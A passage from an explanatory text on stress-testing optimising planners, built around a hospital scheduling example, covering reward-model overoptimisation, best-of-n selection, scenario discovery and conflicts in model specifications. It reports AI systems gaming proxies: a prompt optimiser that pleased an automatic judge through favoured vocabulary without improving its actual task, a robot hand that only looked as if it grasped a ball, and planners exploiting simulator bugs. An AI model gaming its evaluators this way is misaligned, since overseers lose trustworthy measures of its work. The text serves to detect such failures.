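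A plateau is harder to interpret. The planner may have reached the best feasible value, hit a limit the tester imposed (such as the cap on s), or stalled in its search. As with a shadow price of zero, the tester should check which limits the plan has reached before accepting the result.

The total score can also stay the same while the individual objectives change. If the hospital's planner maximises E + P, every full week scores 1, whether it contains 40 hours of planned surgery or none. The tester should then find the tied plan with the lowest P.

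Sometimes the planner switches abruptly to a different kind of plan. In the hospital where changing between the two kinds of surgery takes time, E = s² and P = (1 − s)². Its planner maximises 0.45·E + 0.55·P, and the tester keeps the lower limit on s at 0.4 while gradually raising the upper limit. Until the upper limit reaches 0.70, the best plan stays at s = 0.4, with 16 emergency hours and 36 planned ones. At a limit of 0.71, the planner jumps to s = 0.71, with 50 emergency hours and 8 planned ones, although the score rises only from 0.270 to 0.273.

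A plot of the score would barely register this change, so the tester should plot the decisions too. When two neighbouring settings produce very different plans, testing the setting halfway between them, and repeating, will locate the jump. (A later section describes sudden transitions that Pan and colleagues found as they made trained systems more capable.)

### Reading the winning plan

Metrics cover only the harms that somebody thought of in advance, but a person reading the plan may notice others, because it contains everything the planner decided. If the hospital shows the timetable from step 3 to a theatre nurse, she might see that it books one anaesthetist from early morning until late at night, or that it puts every long planned operation in the last slot of the day, where any overrun will cancel it. E, P and the count of unbooked hours would show neither problem. Extreme plans are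 useful for this kind of review because a fault that is slight in an ordinary timetable is often obvious in an extreme one.

It helps to compare the plans from just before and just after a turning point, and to read several plans with nearly the same score. When a reader finds a harm, the tester adds a measure of it to the record and repeats the earlier steps, because the harm may have begun before anyone noticed it.

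People should examine a plan's effects as well as its wording. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, describes a system that revised a prompt (the standing instructions to a language model) to get higher scores from an automatic judge. One revision raised the share of explanations that the judge passed from 23.1% to 80.0% by adopting vocabulary that the judge favoured. The model's precision at identifying defects, its actual task, did not change. Wahi warns that the effects of a small change in wording may be hard to anticipate, even though anyone can read the prompt. A reviewer who approved the new wording would still have had to check the model's explanations and the defects it identified.

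### Best-of-n selection

Best-of-n selection is usually the easiest way to increase optimization pressure. The planner produces n candidate plans, and the tester keeps the one with the highest score. The tester doesn't have to retrain or redesign the planner, and can generate the candidates in parallel. The winner comes from the top 1% of possible candidates about 10% of the time when n = 10 and about 63% of the time when n = 100.

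The tester doesn't need a new batch for each n. With one pool of K scored plans, ranked from worst to best, the chance that the plan in position j wins when n plans are drawn from the pool is

C(j − 1, n − 1) / C(K, n)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. Take plans 1 to 5 from the hospital's past record, whose values of E are 0.25, 0.44, 0.36, 0.60 and 0.40. If the tester scores them on E with n = 3, plan 4 wins in six of the ten possible draws, plan 2 in three and plan 5 in one. Those three plans have P of 0.40, 0.36 and 0.60, so the winner's average P is 0.6 × 0.40 + 0.3 × 0.36 + 0.1 × 0.60 = 0.408.

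Best-of-n can only choose among plans the planner already tends to produce. The next table shows average results when the hospital draws u uniformly from 0 to 1, draws s from one of two ranges, and keeps the candidate with the highest E.

| n | E and P, with s from 0.4 to 0.6 | E and P, with s from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 and 0.25 | 0.25 and 0.25 |
| 10 | 0.47 and 0.41 | 0.65 and 0.16 |
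| 100 | 0.56 and 0.41 | 0.88 and 0.06 |
| no limit | 0.60 and 0.40 | 1 and 0 |

With the managers' habitual splits, planned surgery would lose only about one more hour a week if n rose from 10 to a million. With free splits, it has already lost nine hours by n = 10. Raising n alone would therefore not have revealed the conflict. A tester who relies on best-of-n has to use a wider range of candidates as well as more of them.

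### What Gao and colleagues measured in 2022

The best-known strength tests concern a proxy and the goal it stands for. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) studied reward models, which are language models trained on comparisons of answers to predict which answer a person would prefer. Developers use them as proxies for human judgement. Asking people at every stage would be expensive, so the researchers used a large reward model, with 6 billion parameters, in place of people. They called its scores "gold".

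They used the gold model to label 100,000 pairs of answers and trained smaller proxies, of 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on most of those labels. Then they optimised a language model's answers against each proxy, using best-of-n and reinforcement learning, which changes the language model itself through many small updates. They recorded the gold score as well as the proxy score.

They measured pressure by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the distribution of final answers has moved from the distribution of original ones. For best-of-n they used

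KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

with natural logarithms. (*Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) gives this as an upper bound rather than an exact value.) It grows slowly. At n = 1,000 it is about 6, and at n = 60,000 about 10. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence, and R for the gain in gold score, they found

best-of-n: R = d(α − β·d)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β·log d)

The constants α and β depend on the proxy and the method. Roughly, α describes the early gain and β how quickly the proxy's errors offset it. Setting the slope to zero gives the distance at which the gold score peaks. For best-of-n, the peak is at d = α/(2β), and the gain falls to zero at twice that distance. For reinforcement learning, the peak is at d = e^(α/β − 1), and the gain falls to zero at about 2.7 times that distance.

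If α were 1 and β were 0.25, the gain from best-of-n would peak at d = 2, which takes about 150 candidates, and return to zero at d = 4, which takes about 24 million. A tester who stopped at 100 candidates would see only improvement.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results up to n = 1,000, then tested its predictions up to n = 60,000. Larger proxies had smaller values of β and held up better under optimisation. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons hardly beat chance. A larger language model gained less from optimisation, but its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence.

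Reinforcement learning needed a far larger KL divergence from the initial model than best-of-n did to achieve the same effect. "Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" therefore warns against using KL divergence to compare the strength of different optimization methods. A hospital tester would make a similar mistake by assuming that a thousand random drafts and a thousand steps of guided search apply equal pressure.

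They also explain why ordinary noise can't account for the fall. Suppose the proxy score is the gold score plus independent noise, and both follow normal distributions. Then the expected gold score always rises with the proxy score, at the rate

(variance of gold) / (variance of gold + variance of noise)

The gain is smaller than the proxy predicts, but it never reverses. They attribute most of the fall to answers unlike any in the proxy's training data, where the proxy's rules of thumb no longer hold. For example, if longer answers were better throughout the training data, the proxy may keep rewarding length after it stops helping. The hospital's straight-line fit failed in the same way when it predicted 135 hours of surgery in theatres staffed for 100.

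### What later work confirms and revises

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula for reinforcement learning also fits methods that train a language model directly on preferences, without a separate reward model. A quadratic curve in d fitted about as well, so the exact form of the curve is less certain than its rise and fall.

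Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, added the amount of data behind the proxy. In their theoretical model, the gain in true reward can't exceed

σ·√(2·min{KL, log(1 + 2pM)})

where σ is the spread of true rewards among answers, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the chance that a given answer suits a given prompt. Until KL reaches the second term, more optimisation can pay off. After that the data set the limit, and further pressure risks only exploiting the proxy's errors. In practice nobody knows p, so the formula shows how a safe level of pressure grows with data but doesn't supply a number.

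Aouad and colleagues tested the data term with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. They raised M, the amount of data, from 600 to 300,000 and took each proxy's highest average gold score at any n up to 8,192. With noise-free labels, √(log M) accounted for 97% to 99% of the variation in those peaks, though log M fitted almost as well for the smallest proxy. Under either fit, the peaks rise slowly with more data. Increasing the data 500 times raises √(log M) by 40%. The gold standard was again a model, and they leave tests with human preferences to future work.

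The main revision concerns whether a fall is inevitable. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, work from the average true quality of candidates at each rank of the proxy score. Write this as Q(r), where r runs from 0 for the lowest-scoring candidates to 1 for the highest. The average true quality of the winner is then

V(n) = ∫ Q(r)·n·r^(n−1) dr, from r = 0 to 1

As n grows, the weight n·r^(n−1) concentrates near r = 1, so V depends increasingly on the top of the ranking. V can fall only if Q falls over some range of r.

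Whether Q falls near the top depends on how often the proxy makes very large errors. Suppose first that the errors are independent of true quality. If they are normally distributed, very large errors are so rare that a very high score usually belongs to a good candidate, and V keeps rising. If they follow a Laplace distribution, which has heavier tails, V levels off. With much heavier tails, an extreme score comes mostly from an extreme error, which a bad candidate is about as likely to have as a good one, so V falls back towards the average for a random choice. If instead the errors are largest for bad candidates, best-of-n can do worse than choosing at random even when the errors are normally distributed.

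Gui and colleagues examined 13 reward models on five tasks, with up to 32 answers to choose from. In six of the 65 combinations, answers in the top eighth of scores were worse than average, and all six involved writing computer code. Only one of the six met their strict test for a rise followed by a fall. Its accuracy peaked with two answers to choose from and was about 6 percentage points lower with 32. In three others, accuracy fell as soon as the selector had more than one answer to compare, by 8 to 17 points. The remaining combinations passed only for pools of up to 32 answers, and they warn against extrapolating a rising curve beyond the size of the pool.

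Results can also differ on a single task. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) reports that ordinary best-of-n first gains and then loses accuracy as n grows on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Gui and colleagues tested four reward models on GSM8K with up to 256 answers and found no statistically clear fall in accuracy. A tester can't assume that a published curve applies to a different proxy, even for the same task.

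The evidence is also mixed on whether a simple accuracy test could replace the strength test. In the 65 combinations, a reward model's accuracy at ranking pairs of answers was about as good a predictor of where limiting n would help as the statistic Gui and colleagues designed for the purpose. But *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) found that accuracy on familiar data did not by itself predict how useful a reward model was in training. The results may differ because best-of-n chooses from a fixed pool, while training can move a language model towards answers that the accuracy test never included. Accuracy on past plans is weak evidence if the planner will learn after it is deployed.

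Wahi points out that a constant score gives no assurance either, and that true quality can start to fall while the score is still rising. In his worked example, the planner has five possible outputs, and the proxy gives its highest score to a rare, poor one. With no selection (n = 1), the proxy and true scores average 0.30 and 0.31. They rise to 0.78 and 0.68 at n = 8, but by n = 100 the proxy score is 0.95 and the true score is 0.29, lower than with no selection. When the proxy instead overrates a common output, the true score falls immediately, to 0.18 at n = 2. The tester therefore needs to try many small values of n and a few large ones, which doubling n at each step provides.

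Floors need the same testing as scores. In *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling*, Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto (2026) found that when a learned filter enforces a safety floor, choosing from more candidates can make the selected one more likely to break the true floor. The trend reversed with a different reward model.

### False results and how to check for them

A planner that searches hard is likely to find any error in the simulator that raises its score. Suppose the hospital's program counts an operation that runs past midnight in full on both days. The planner then moves long operations to late evening and reports E = 0.7 and P = 0.5, although the theatres are staffed for a total of only 1. The double-counted hours hide the conflict. The tester should recalculate the winning plan's results by a separate method and check them against limits that no real plan can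 break, such as E + P ≤ C. After fixing the bug, the tester should repeat the whole test, since weaker searches may have exploited it too.

An optimiser can also get stuck at a local optimum, a plan that scores higher than any similar plan but lower than some very different one. The hospital described earlier loses 20 theatre hours to a standby team whenever emergencies take more than half the used hours. A planner that maximises E in small steps climbs to s = 0.5, where E and P are both 0.5. It stops there because the next step, to s = 0.51, lowers E to 0.41. E would pass 0.5 again at s = 0.625 and reach 0.8 at s = 1, with no planned surgery, but the curve looks like a harmless plateau.

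To check for this, the tester restarts the search from several very different plans, including the extremes of each decision. The tester can also remove some rules and solve the simpler problem exactly. Without the standby rule, E could reach 1. The gap between 0.5 and 1 doesn't prove that a better plan exists under the real rules, but it means the plateau still needs an explanation.

The evaluator may share the proxy's errors. If the hospital estimates urgent patients treated by multiplying emergency hours by a fixed number, the estimate will rise with E even if the planner fills those hours with slow, minor cases. The tester needs a measurement from a different source, such as patients' records. Adding more judges may not help because, as Wahi notes, a panel of automatic judges can share a preference for long answers or familiar phrases.

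People can have the same blind spot. Gao and colleagues mention a robot hand trained on human feedback that learned to look as if it were grasping a ball without actually grasping it. They acknowledge that their own experiments can't detect such errors, because the gold model defines what counts as correct. One check is to give the evaluator plans that score well on the proxy but that experts know are bad. If it approves them, its agreement with the proxy is little evidence that a plan is good. Wahi describes a related check, called a canary, for a planner that may have seen the answers. The tester includes a case whose official answer is deliberately wrong. A system that gives that wrong answer may have found the answer key, though Wahi treats this as a reason to investigate rather than proof.

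Finally, the test may reach extremes that the deployed planner never would. A hospital is unlikely to cancel all planned surgery, so its managers might dismiss step 5 of the strength test. The tester should therefore report the weakest setting that causes a serious loss, and compare it with the limits that the software or the rules will enforce. With shared theatres, P falls below its floor once s passes 0.6, and the loss becomes serious beyond 0.65, so the warning applies to quite ordinary plans. If a serious loss began only at s = 0.95 and the software capped s at 0.8, the warning would be a false alarm for this planner.

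The same comparison works for search. Suppose the proxy is wrong only about the top 0.1% of candidates. By a bound from Gui and colleagues, this error can change the winner's average true quality by at most 3% of its full range when the search compares 32 candidates, but by up to 63% when it compares 1,000. A hospital that compares 32 drafts could reasonably accept that risk, but it should repeat the test before buying a computer that compares 1,000.

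## Varying the situations in which the planner works

A scenario sweep changes the outside conditions: how many staff come to work, how many emergencies arrive, and whether the equipment works. The planner and its objectives stay the same, unlike in the strength test, which changed the planner and held the conditions fixed. Each combination of conditions is called a scenario. The aim is to find situations like the influenza week before they happen.

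### The procedure

1. List the outside conditions that could change, with a range for each. Include conditions that have never varied in the hospital's records.
2. Sample scenarios widely across those ranges. Change several conditions together as well as one at a time.
3. In each scenario, run the plan the hospital intends to use. Then let the planner search again for a better one.
4. Mark the scenarios in which no plan meets all the floors.
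5. Describe the marked region in a few simple rules.

Step 3 needs both runs because a plan can fail in a scenario where another plan would succeed. For example, E and P could both have floors of 0.4, while the theatres are always full (u = 1) and staff shortages lower the capacity C.

| C | E and P, split fixed at s = 0.6 | E and P, split fixed at s = 0.5 | Can any plan meet both floors? |
|---|---|---|---|
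| 1.00 | 0.60 and 0.40 | 0.50 and 0.50 | yes |
| 0.90 | 0.54 and 0.36 | 0.45 and 0.45 | yes |
| 0.80 | 0.48 and 0.32 | 0.40 and 0.40 | yes, only s = 0.5 |
| 0.75 | 0.45 and 0.30 | 0.375 and 0.375 | no |

The 60/40 split breaks the floor on planned surgery as soon as anyone is absent, but the floors themselves conflict exactly when C is below 0.8, because they add up to 0.8 and E + P can't exceed C. At C = 0.9, an even split meets both floors, so the hospital needs a better plan, or a planner that is free to change its plan. Below 0.8, a better planner won't help, and someone has to lower a floor or find more capacity.

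Searching again in each scenario assumes that the planner will learn the conditions in time to respond. For example, the emergency floor might rise to 0.55 in winter and the planned floor to 0.55 in summer, while the other floor stays at 0.4. At normal capacity, any split from 0.55 to 0.6 works in winter, and any split from 0.4 to 0.45 works in summer. If the hospital has to fix one split for the whole year, no plan works in both seasons, even though separate searches would find a workable split for each. The test should therefore give the planner only the information it will have when it makes the real decision.

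As with sets of goals, the tester should mark a scenario as unresolved if the search fails without proving that no plan exists.

### Describing the failures in simple rules

When only C varies, the rule is that C is below 0.8. Rules are harder to find when several conditions act together. An operation needs both staff and sterile instruments. Let a be the share of sessions with enough staff and f the share with enough instruments, each spread evenly from 0.85 to 1. If the two shortages affect sessions independently, C = a·f. Neither shortage alone takes C below 0.85, but together they can reduce it to 0.72. C is below 0.8 in about 18% of the scenarios, and a tester who changed one condition at a time would find none of them.

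Researchers call this step scenario discovery. *Evaluating simulation-derived scenarios for effective decision support* (Parker, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2015) describes it as a quantitative method that defines a scenario as a set of future conditions in which a proposed policy misses its goals. A "scenario" here is a region of conditions rather than a single setting.

A common algorithm for the task is PRIM, the patient rule induction method, which Friedman and Fisher described in 1999. It starts with a box that contains every sampled case. According to the documentation of TMIP-EMAT, a software toolkit for exploring transport models, the algorithm then compares smaller candidate boxes, and the analyst controls how much smaller they are. PRIM picks the box with the largest relative improvement in the outcomes of interest and repeats the process on it until it meets a stopping rule.

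In the hospital example, removing the 5% of scenarios with the most staff raises the share of failures in the box from 17.8% to 18.8%, because none of the removed scenarios fail. Removing the 5% with the fewest staff would lower it to 15.7%. PRIM therefore removes either the 5% with the most staff or the 5% with the most instruments, and continues from there.

The analyst has to decide where to set the rule's limits. The rule "a and f are both below 0.90" captures 61% of the failures (its coverage), and 98% of the scenarios it describes fail (its density). Raising both limits to 0.92 increases coverage to 90% but lowers density to 74%. A tester should report both measures, because a rule with high density may miss many of the failures.

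### A water plan that failed in 120 cases out of 200

Scenario discovery is part of robust decision making, a method for choosing plans when people don't know, or can't agree on, how likely different futures are. *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013) describes the method as reversing the usual analysis, which predicts the future and then chooses a plan to suit it. Analysts instead start with a plan, run it under hundreds or thousands of sets of assumptions, and look for what the failures have in common. They then revise the plan and repeat the process.

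One of their examples is the 2005 plan of the Inland Empire Utilities Agency, a water wholesaler in Southern California. The agency intended to increase its use of groundwater by 75% and of recycled water by 600%, but had not considered climate change. The researchers ran the plan through 200 cases with different assumptions about the climate, how well the agency carried out its projects, the price of imported water and the use of water-saving technology. They counted a case as a failure if the plan and any shortages together cost at least 20% more than the agency's best estimate.

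The plan failed in 120 cases. Of the six uncertain conditions, three in combination led to high costs: at least 10% less rain and snow, at least 3% less of it percolating into the region's aquifers, and a larger effect of climate on imported water than expected. Any one of these alone did little harm.

In most of the 120 futures where that plan failed, a different plan could have worked. When the researchers kept the same first steps but let the agency compare supply with demand every five years and adjust the plan, the number of failures fell to about 30. The agency chose a version that also expanded recycling and the storage of surplus water. That version failed in 25 futures. Another version, with every improvement the researchers considered, removed almost all the failures but would have been harder to carry out. The cost measure didn't include that difficulty, so the agency had to weigh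 it separately.

The number of failures, 120, depends on the ranges the researchers chose for each condition, so it doesn't mean that the plan had a 60% chance of failing.

The second example from Lempert and colleagues shows how much a result can depend on one fixed assumption. In 2007, when Congress was considering whether to renew a federal guarantee for terrorism insurance, the Congressional Budget Office and the Treasury estimated that renewal would cost taxpayers money. Both assumed that Congress would pay nothing to uninsured owners after a large attack. Lempert and colleagues varied that assumption along with 16 others and found that the guarantee would save taxpayers money at almost any other level of compensation.

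Bryant and Lempert (2010) presented scenario discovery as a computer-assisted method, and Kasprzyk and colleagues (2013) added a search for good trade-offs before the sweep. *Coping with the Wickedness of Public Policy Problems* calls this extension multiobjective robust decision making. In *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty*, Lempert (2025) presents robust decision making in general as an analysis of many scenarios and objectives.

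For the hospital, the combination narrows the choice of split. At normal capacity, every full week with a split from 0.4 to 0.6 is on the Pareto front and meets both floors, so the front gives no reason to prefer one of these splits. At C = 0.85, only splits from 0.47 to 0.53 still pass. But a search under normal conditions may miss plans that are worth having only in a bad week, such as borrowing theatres from another hospital, so the tester should search again within the worst scenarios.

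### How often random sampling misses a conflict

If a share p of the possible scenarios fail, the chance that n independent random draws include none of them is (1 − p)ⁿ. C is below 0.8 in 1% of the hospital's sampled scenarios, so 100 draws miss the conflict with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%, and 300 draws miss it with probability 5%. At ten minutes per search, 300 searches take about two days. If only 0.1% of scenarios fail, reducing the probability to 5% takes about 3,000 draws, or about three weeks of searches.

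A conflict this rare can still matter soon after deployment. If each real week had an independent 1% chance of C being below 0.8, the hospital would have a 41% chance of at least one such week in its first year.

The value of p depends on how the tester samples. If C is equally likely to take any value from 0.6 to 1, half the draws fall below 0.8 and a few are enough to find the conflict. If the tester draws scenarios from a year of records in which C stayed at 1, no number of draws will find it. It is therefore better to sample wide ranges first and estimate afterwards how often the bad scenarios are likely to happen.

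Sampling each condition separately can also make a dangerous combination look rarer than it is. If staff sickness and a surge in emergencies each affect 10% of weeks, independent sampling puts them together in 1% of scenarios. An influenza outbreak would cause both, so they could coincide in close to 10% of weeks.

Testing every combination is rarely practical. Even five settings for each of six conditions make 15,625 scenarios.

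### Searching for bad scenarios

Instead of drawing more scenarios at random, the tester can use a second optimiser to look for bad ones. It needs a score for how close each scenario comes to failure. For the hospital, one such score is the margin by which the best available plan clears its tighter floor:

margin = max over plans of min(E − 0.4, P − 0.4) = C/2 − 0.4

The best plan for this purpose is a full week with an even split. Its margin is 0.10 in a normal week, zero at C = 0.8 and negative below that. The planner searches for the plan with the highest margin, and the second optimiser searches for the scenario that makes this highest margin as low as possible.

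Starting from full staff and full instruments, any reduction in a or f lowers the margin, even before a floor fails. The search therefore moves directly towards the scenario in which both are 0.85. There the margin is −0.04, so each kind of surgery falls about four hours short. A pass-or-fail mark couldn't guide the search, because it doesn't change until both shortages are large.

The tester has to limit the search, because otherwise the worst scenario is always one in which nobody comes to work. The tester can allow only plausible conditions, or look for the most likely scenario in which the floors fail, an approach that financial risk managers call reverse stress testing.

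Which failure is most likely depends on what the tester assumes about rare events. Suppose shortages of staff and instruments are independent, equally common and can be of any size. If each extra percentage point of shortage makes a scenario less likely by the same factor (an exponential distribution), C is most likely to fall to 0.8 because of one shortage alone, such as a fifth of the sessions lacking staff while none lack instruments. If the likelihoods instead follow one half of a bell curve, large shortages become rare much faster, and C is most likely to fall to 0.8 because a and f both fall to about 0.89. A hospital that is well prepared for one of these failures could be unprepared for the other.

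### Extreme but plausible scenarios

Records often contain few extreme events or none. Deo (2026), in *Generating Plausible Stress Scenarios via Large Deviations*, proposes a way to produce them from ordinary records of financial risks. Large-deviations theory, the mathematics of very rare events, shows that under certain conditions a very large loss usually comes from something close to the most likely combination of causes. Deo's method stretches each recorded case and keeps those whose loss then exceeds a chosen threshold. If a case has risk factors of size z₁, z₂ and so on, and s is greater than 1, factor j becomes

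zⱼ · s^κⱼ, where κⱼ = log(1 + zⱼ) / log(1 + largest z)

The largest factor is multiplied by s, and the others are multiplied by less. With s = 2, factors of 10 and 1 become 20 and 1.22.

Deo tested this on a simulated reinsurance network with 10 sources of loss and 30 firms, using a threshold that the true model exceeds once in 1,000 cases. A standard generator (a Gaussian copula) had the correct distribution for each source of loss and linked the sources through their correlations. It should have produced about 100 cases above the threshold in 100,000 draws, but it produced none. Deo's method came close to the true pattern of large losses using at most 1,000 simulated records. A tester who matches the history of each condition and the correlations between conditions may still miss harmful combinations.

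Stretching can't add a cause that is missing from the records, because a factor of zero stays at zero. For example, if no recorded week had a staff shortage, no value of s will produce one.

A scenario can also contain the right shock but leave out what usually comes with it. Cai, Haugh and Li (2026), in *When Stress Tests Miss the Risk*, point out that standard financial stress tests change a few factors and hold the rest fixed. In their example, an investor has sold an option that loses money when a share index rises. The test raises interest rates by 0.3 percentage points, changes nothing else, and shows a gain of $3. But in their model, higher interest rates tend to come with lower credit spreads (the extra interest that riskier borrowers pay), and lower spreads push the index up. With the spread at its expected value, the gain becomes a loss of about $15. Allowing for the remaining uncertainty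 brings the expected loss to $18.04. These figures illustrate how such an error arises, but the model is too simplified to show how large the error usually is.

A hospital tester would make the same mistake by lowering C to 0.85 for an influenza week but leaving the emergency floor at 0.4. The two floors would then add up to 0.80, which is within C. But if the outbreak raises the need for emergency surgery to 0.48, they add up to 0.88 and exceed C.

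Cai and colleagues also warn about traders who know which factors the risk manager tests. Such a trader can build a portfolio that is barely exposed to those factors but highly exposed to others. Developers can create a similar problem unintentionally if they adjust a planner until it passes a fixed list of scenarios, because its weaknesses may remain in conditions that aren't on the list. The tester should therefore hold some scenarios back until the end.

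They also recommend checking the tests against real events. Each day, a risk manager can enter the conditions that occurred and compare the predicted result with the actual one. The hospital could do this every week. However, good predictions in ordinary weeks would not guarantee good ones in extreme weeks. Cai and colleagues make a similar point about prediction intervals that are accurate only on average.

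### Boundary conditions and the mine pump

A scenario sweep needs a simulator, but when engineers have written the goals as precise rules, software can sometimes find the situations where the goals conflict from the rules alone. The usual example is a pump that keeps a mine from flooding. If the water is high, the pump must be on at the next step. If methane is present, the pump must be off at the next step, because running it could cause an explosion. The goals conflict when high water and methane occur together, because the pump would have to be both on and off.

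High water with methane is therefore a boundary condition. Xia, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Identifying Boundary Conditions with the Syntax and Semantic Information of Goals*, state the formal definition. If Dom stands for facts that always hold in the system's surroundings, G for all the goals together and B for the situation, then B is a boundary condition if it meets three requirements:

1. Logical inconsistency: Dom, G and B can't all be true.
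2. Minimality: if any one goal is dropped, the remaining goals can be true together with Dom and B.
3. Non-triviality: B is not merely the statement that the goals are not all met.

When B describes a single situation, the first two requirements make the goals a minimal unsolvable subset within it.

For the hospital's two floors, "C is below 0.8" meets all three requirements. "C is below 0.4" fails the second, because the hospital could not then meet either floor on its own. "At least one floor is missed" fails the third, because it would also be true of a normal week in which the theatres were half empty, so it doesn't explain why the floors conflict.

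To automate the search, engineers write the goals in linear temporal logic, which adds operators such as "always", "eventually" and "at the next step" to ordinary logic. A program proposes candidate situations, and a logic solver checks whether each one meets the three requirements. *Structural Similarity of Boundary Conditions and an Efficient Local Search Algorithm* (Zhong, Wan and colleagues, 2021) reports that many boundary conditions differ by only a symbol or two. For example, "High water and methane are always present" is a boundary condition for the pump, and changing "always" to "eventually" gives a much more general one. The paper's program searches by making such small changes. In almost all the test cases, it found about ten times as many boundary conditions as two earlier methods.

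A search can return a burdensome number of boundary conditions. Luo, Wan and colleagues (2021), in *How to Identify Boundary Conditions with Contrasty Metric?*, mention an earlier search that found more than 100 for the London Ambulance Service. In most of the cases they studied, many of the conditions described the same conflict. They therefore drop a condition if it stops being a boundary condition once the situations covered by another one are excluded.

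The mine pump example shows how redundancy can distort estimates of likelihood. One complicated condition seemed more likely than high water with methane. But in four of the five situations it covered, the pump had failed to come on after high water. With those four removed, high water with methane was more likely.

Xia and colleagues found a way to construct boundary conditions directly from the goals. It was more than 1,000 times faster than the previous best method, but its results were hard to use. One result amounts to "either the water is high now and the pump is off at the next step, or at some time methane is present and the pump is on at the next step". Each half describes the pump breaking one goal, but neither mentions high water and methane occurring together, which is what makes the goals conflict. The condition meets the third requirement only because the word "now" makes it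 slightly different from a plain denial of the goals. Their second method takes a sequence of events that breaks one goal and a sequence that breaks the other, then merges them, which again gives high water with methane.

These methods have worked mainly on small specifications. Checking a formula in linear temporal logic is PSPACE-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. Of the 16 specifications Zhong and colleagues used, 12 have three goals or fewer, and the largest has 21 goals and 16 yes-or-no variables. Heuristic searches can also miss boundary conditions, so finding none doesn't show that none exist. Because the variables are yes-or-no, someone at the hospital would have to turn "C is below 0.8" into a statement such as "capacity is low" before using these tools.

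Finding a boundary condition doesn't settle what to do about it. In *ACoRe*, Carvalho, Degiovanni and colleagues (2023) discuss two repairs that other researchers wrote by hand for the mine pump. One runs the pump at high water only if there is no methane, which risks a flood. The other stops the pump for methane only if the water is not high, which risks an explosion. Both repairs are logically consistent, so people have to choose which risk to take.

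The program ACoRe searches for small changes to the goals that remove the known boundary conditions. It can generate both mine pump repairs, and it produced repairs for all 25 specifications in its test. Its genetic searches came close to three of the eight handwritten repairs available for comparison. An engineer can use its output as a list of options, but still needs to check each one against the purpose of the original goals.

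### Conflicts in written instructions for language models

Developers of language models also write specifications for how their models should behave, but in ordinary language, which a logic solver can't check. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences Among Language Models* (Zhang, Sleight and colleagues, 2025) searched for conflicts by generating requests that force a choice between two values.

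The researchers started with 3,307 values that Claude models had expressed in real conversations, drew 150,000 random pairs, and had language models write a request for each pair. In one request, a user about to address a company's board wants a paragraph promising, without caveats, that moving to the cloud will cut IT costs by 50%. This sets task adherence against business optimisation. In other versions of the requests, the user leaned towards one of the two values. The final collection held over 410,000 scenarios, including a varied subset of 300,000.

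Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI responded to the requests. An automatic grader scored each response on both values, from 0 (strongly opposes the value) to 6 (strongly favours it). For each value, the researchers computed the standard deviation of the scores across the models, and used the larger of the two to measure disagreement. Their threshold for high disagreement was 1.5, which is the standard deviation when half the models score 6 and half score 3. More than 70,000 scenarios showed substantial disagreement across most of the models.

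The researchers expected disagreement between models to reveal problems in a specification, because models trained on unclear or contradictory instructions are more likely to behave differently. They tested this with five OpenAI models and OpenAI's published specification. Three language models judged by majority vote whether each response complied, and the researchers counted "ambiguous" as a failure. One of the judges, o3, was also among the five models tested. All five models failed in 1.1% of 1,000 scenarios drawn at random from the whole collection, and in 5.1% of 1,000 scenarios where the OpenAI models disagreed strongly.

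A scenario that all five models fail resembles a week in which no plan meets the hospital's floors, but it is weaker evidence of a conflict, since a sixth response might have complied. Zhang and colleagues read some of these cases and found contradictions. For example, one part of the specification required models to assume good intentions, while the safety rules supported refusing the same request. But at least one model passed in about 95% of the high-disagreement scenarios, so disagreement alone doesn't show that the instructions are impossible to follow.

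The counts also depend heavily on the judges. Their Fleiss' kappa was only 0.42, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. One judge flagged 48% of the responses and the other two flagged about 36%. In the scenarios with the most disagreement, all five models failed 9.7% of the time by majority vote, but 49.4% if an objection from any one judge was enough. Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the differences to conflicting readings of the specification rather than mistakes. If they are right, the low agreement is a sign of unclear wording, but it also makes 5.1% a poor estimate of how often the specification contradicts itself.

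A tester who looked only at disagreements would miss conflicts that every model resolves in the same way. All the OpenAI models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good, for instance, and by the researchers' account this broke a rule about presenting views from across the range of opinion. Such cases may be numerous. At the measured rates, the whole collection would contain roughly 4,500 scenarios that all five models fail, and the 26,295 scenarios with high disagreement among OpenAI's models would contain about 1,300 of them. (Part of the difference arises because the researchers removed near-duplicates from the smaller set.)

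The collection underrepresents real biological and chemical risks because the models that wrote the requests refused to produce many of the most dangerous ones. Each request also set only two values against each other, so the search was not designed to find principles that conflict only when three or more apply at once.

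## How far a clean result can be trusted

A clean result means the tests found no serious conflict, so how far it can be trusted depends on how likely they were to find one if it existed. There appears to be no published estimate of how often the methods in the earlier sections miss conflicts that appear only under strong joint optimisation. A tester can still calculate part of the answer from how hard the tester and the planner each search, and learn more from experiments on systems with known faults.

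### When the planner searches harder than the tester

Suppose one draft timetable in 10,000 gets a very high score by filling the emergency hours with short, minor cases while urgent patients wait. A tester who samples 1,000 drafts at random has a 9.5% chance (1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰) of seeing at least one such timetable. A planner that compares 100,000 drafts has a more than 99.99% chance of finding one, and picks it if it scores best.

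About 30,000 drafts would cut the tester's chance of missing it to 5%, but in practice the tester doesn't know how rare the bad plans are. If they make up a share p of all drafts, the tester samples n and the planner compares N, then the chance that the tester misses them all and the planner finds one is

(1 − p)ⁿ · (1 − (1 − p)ᴺ)

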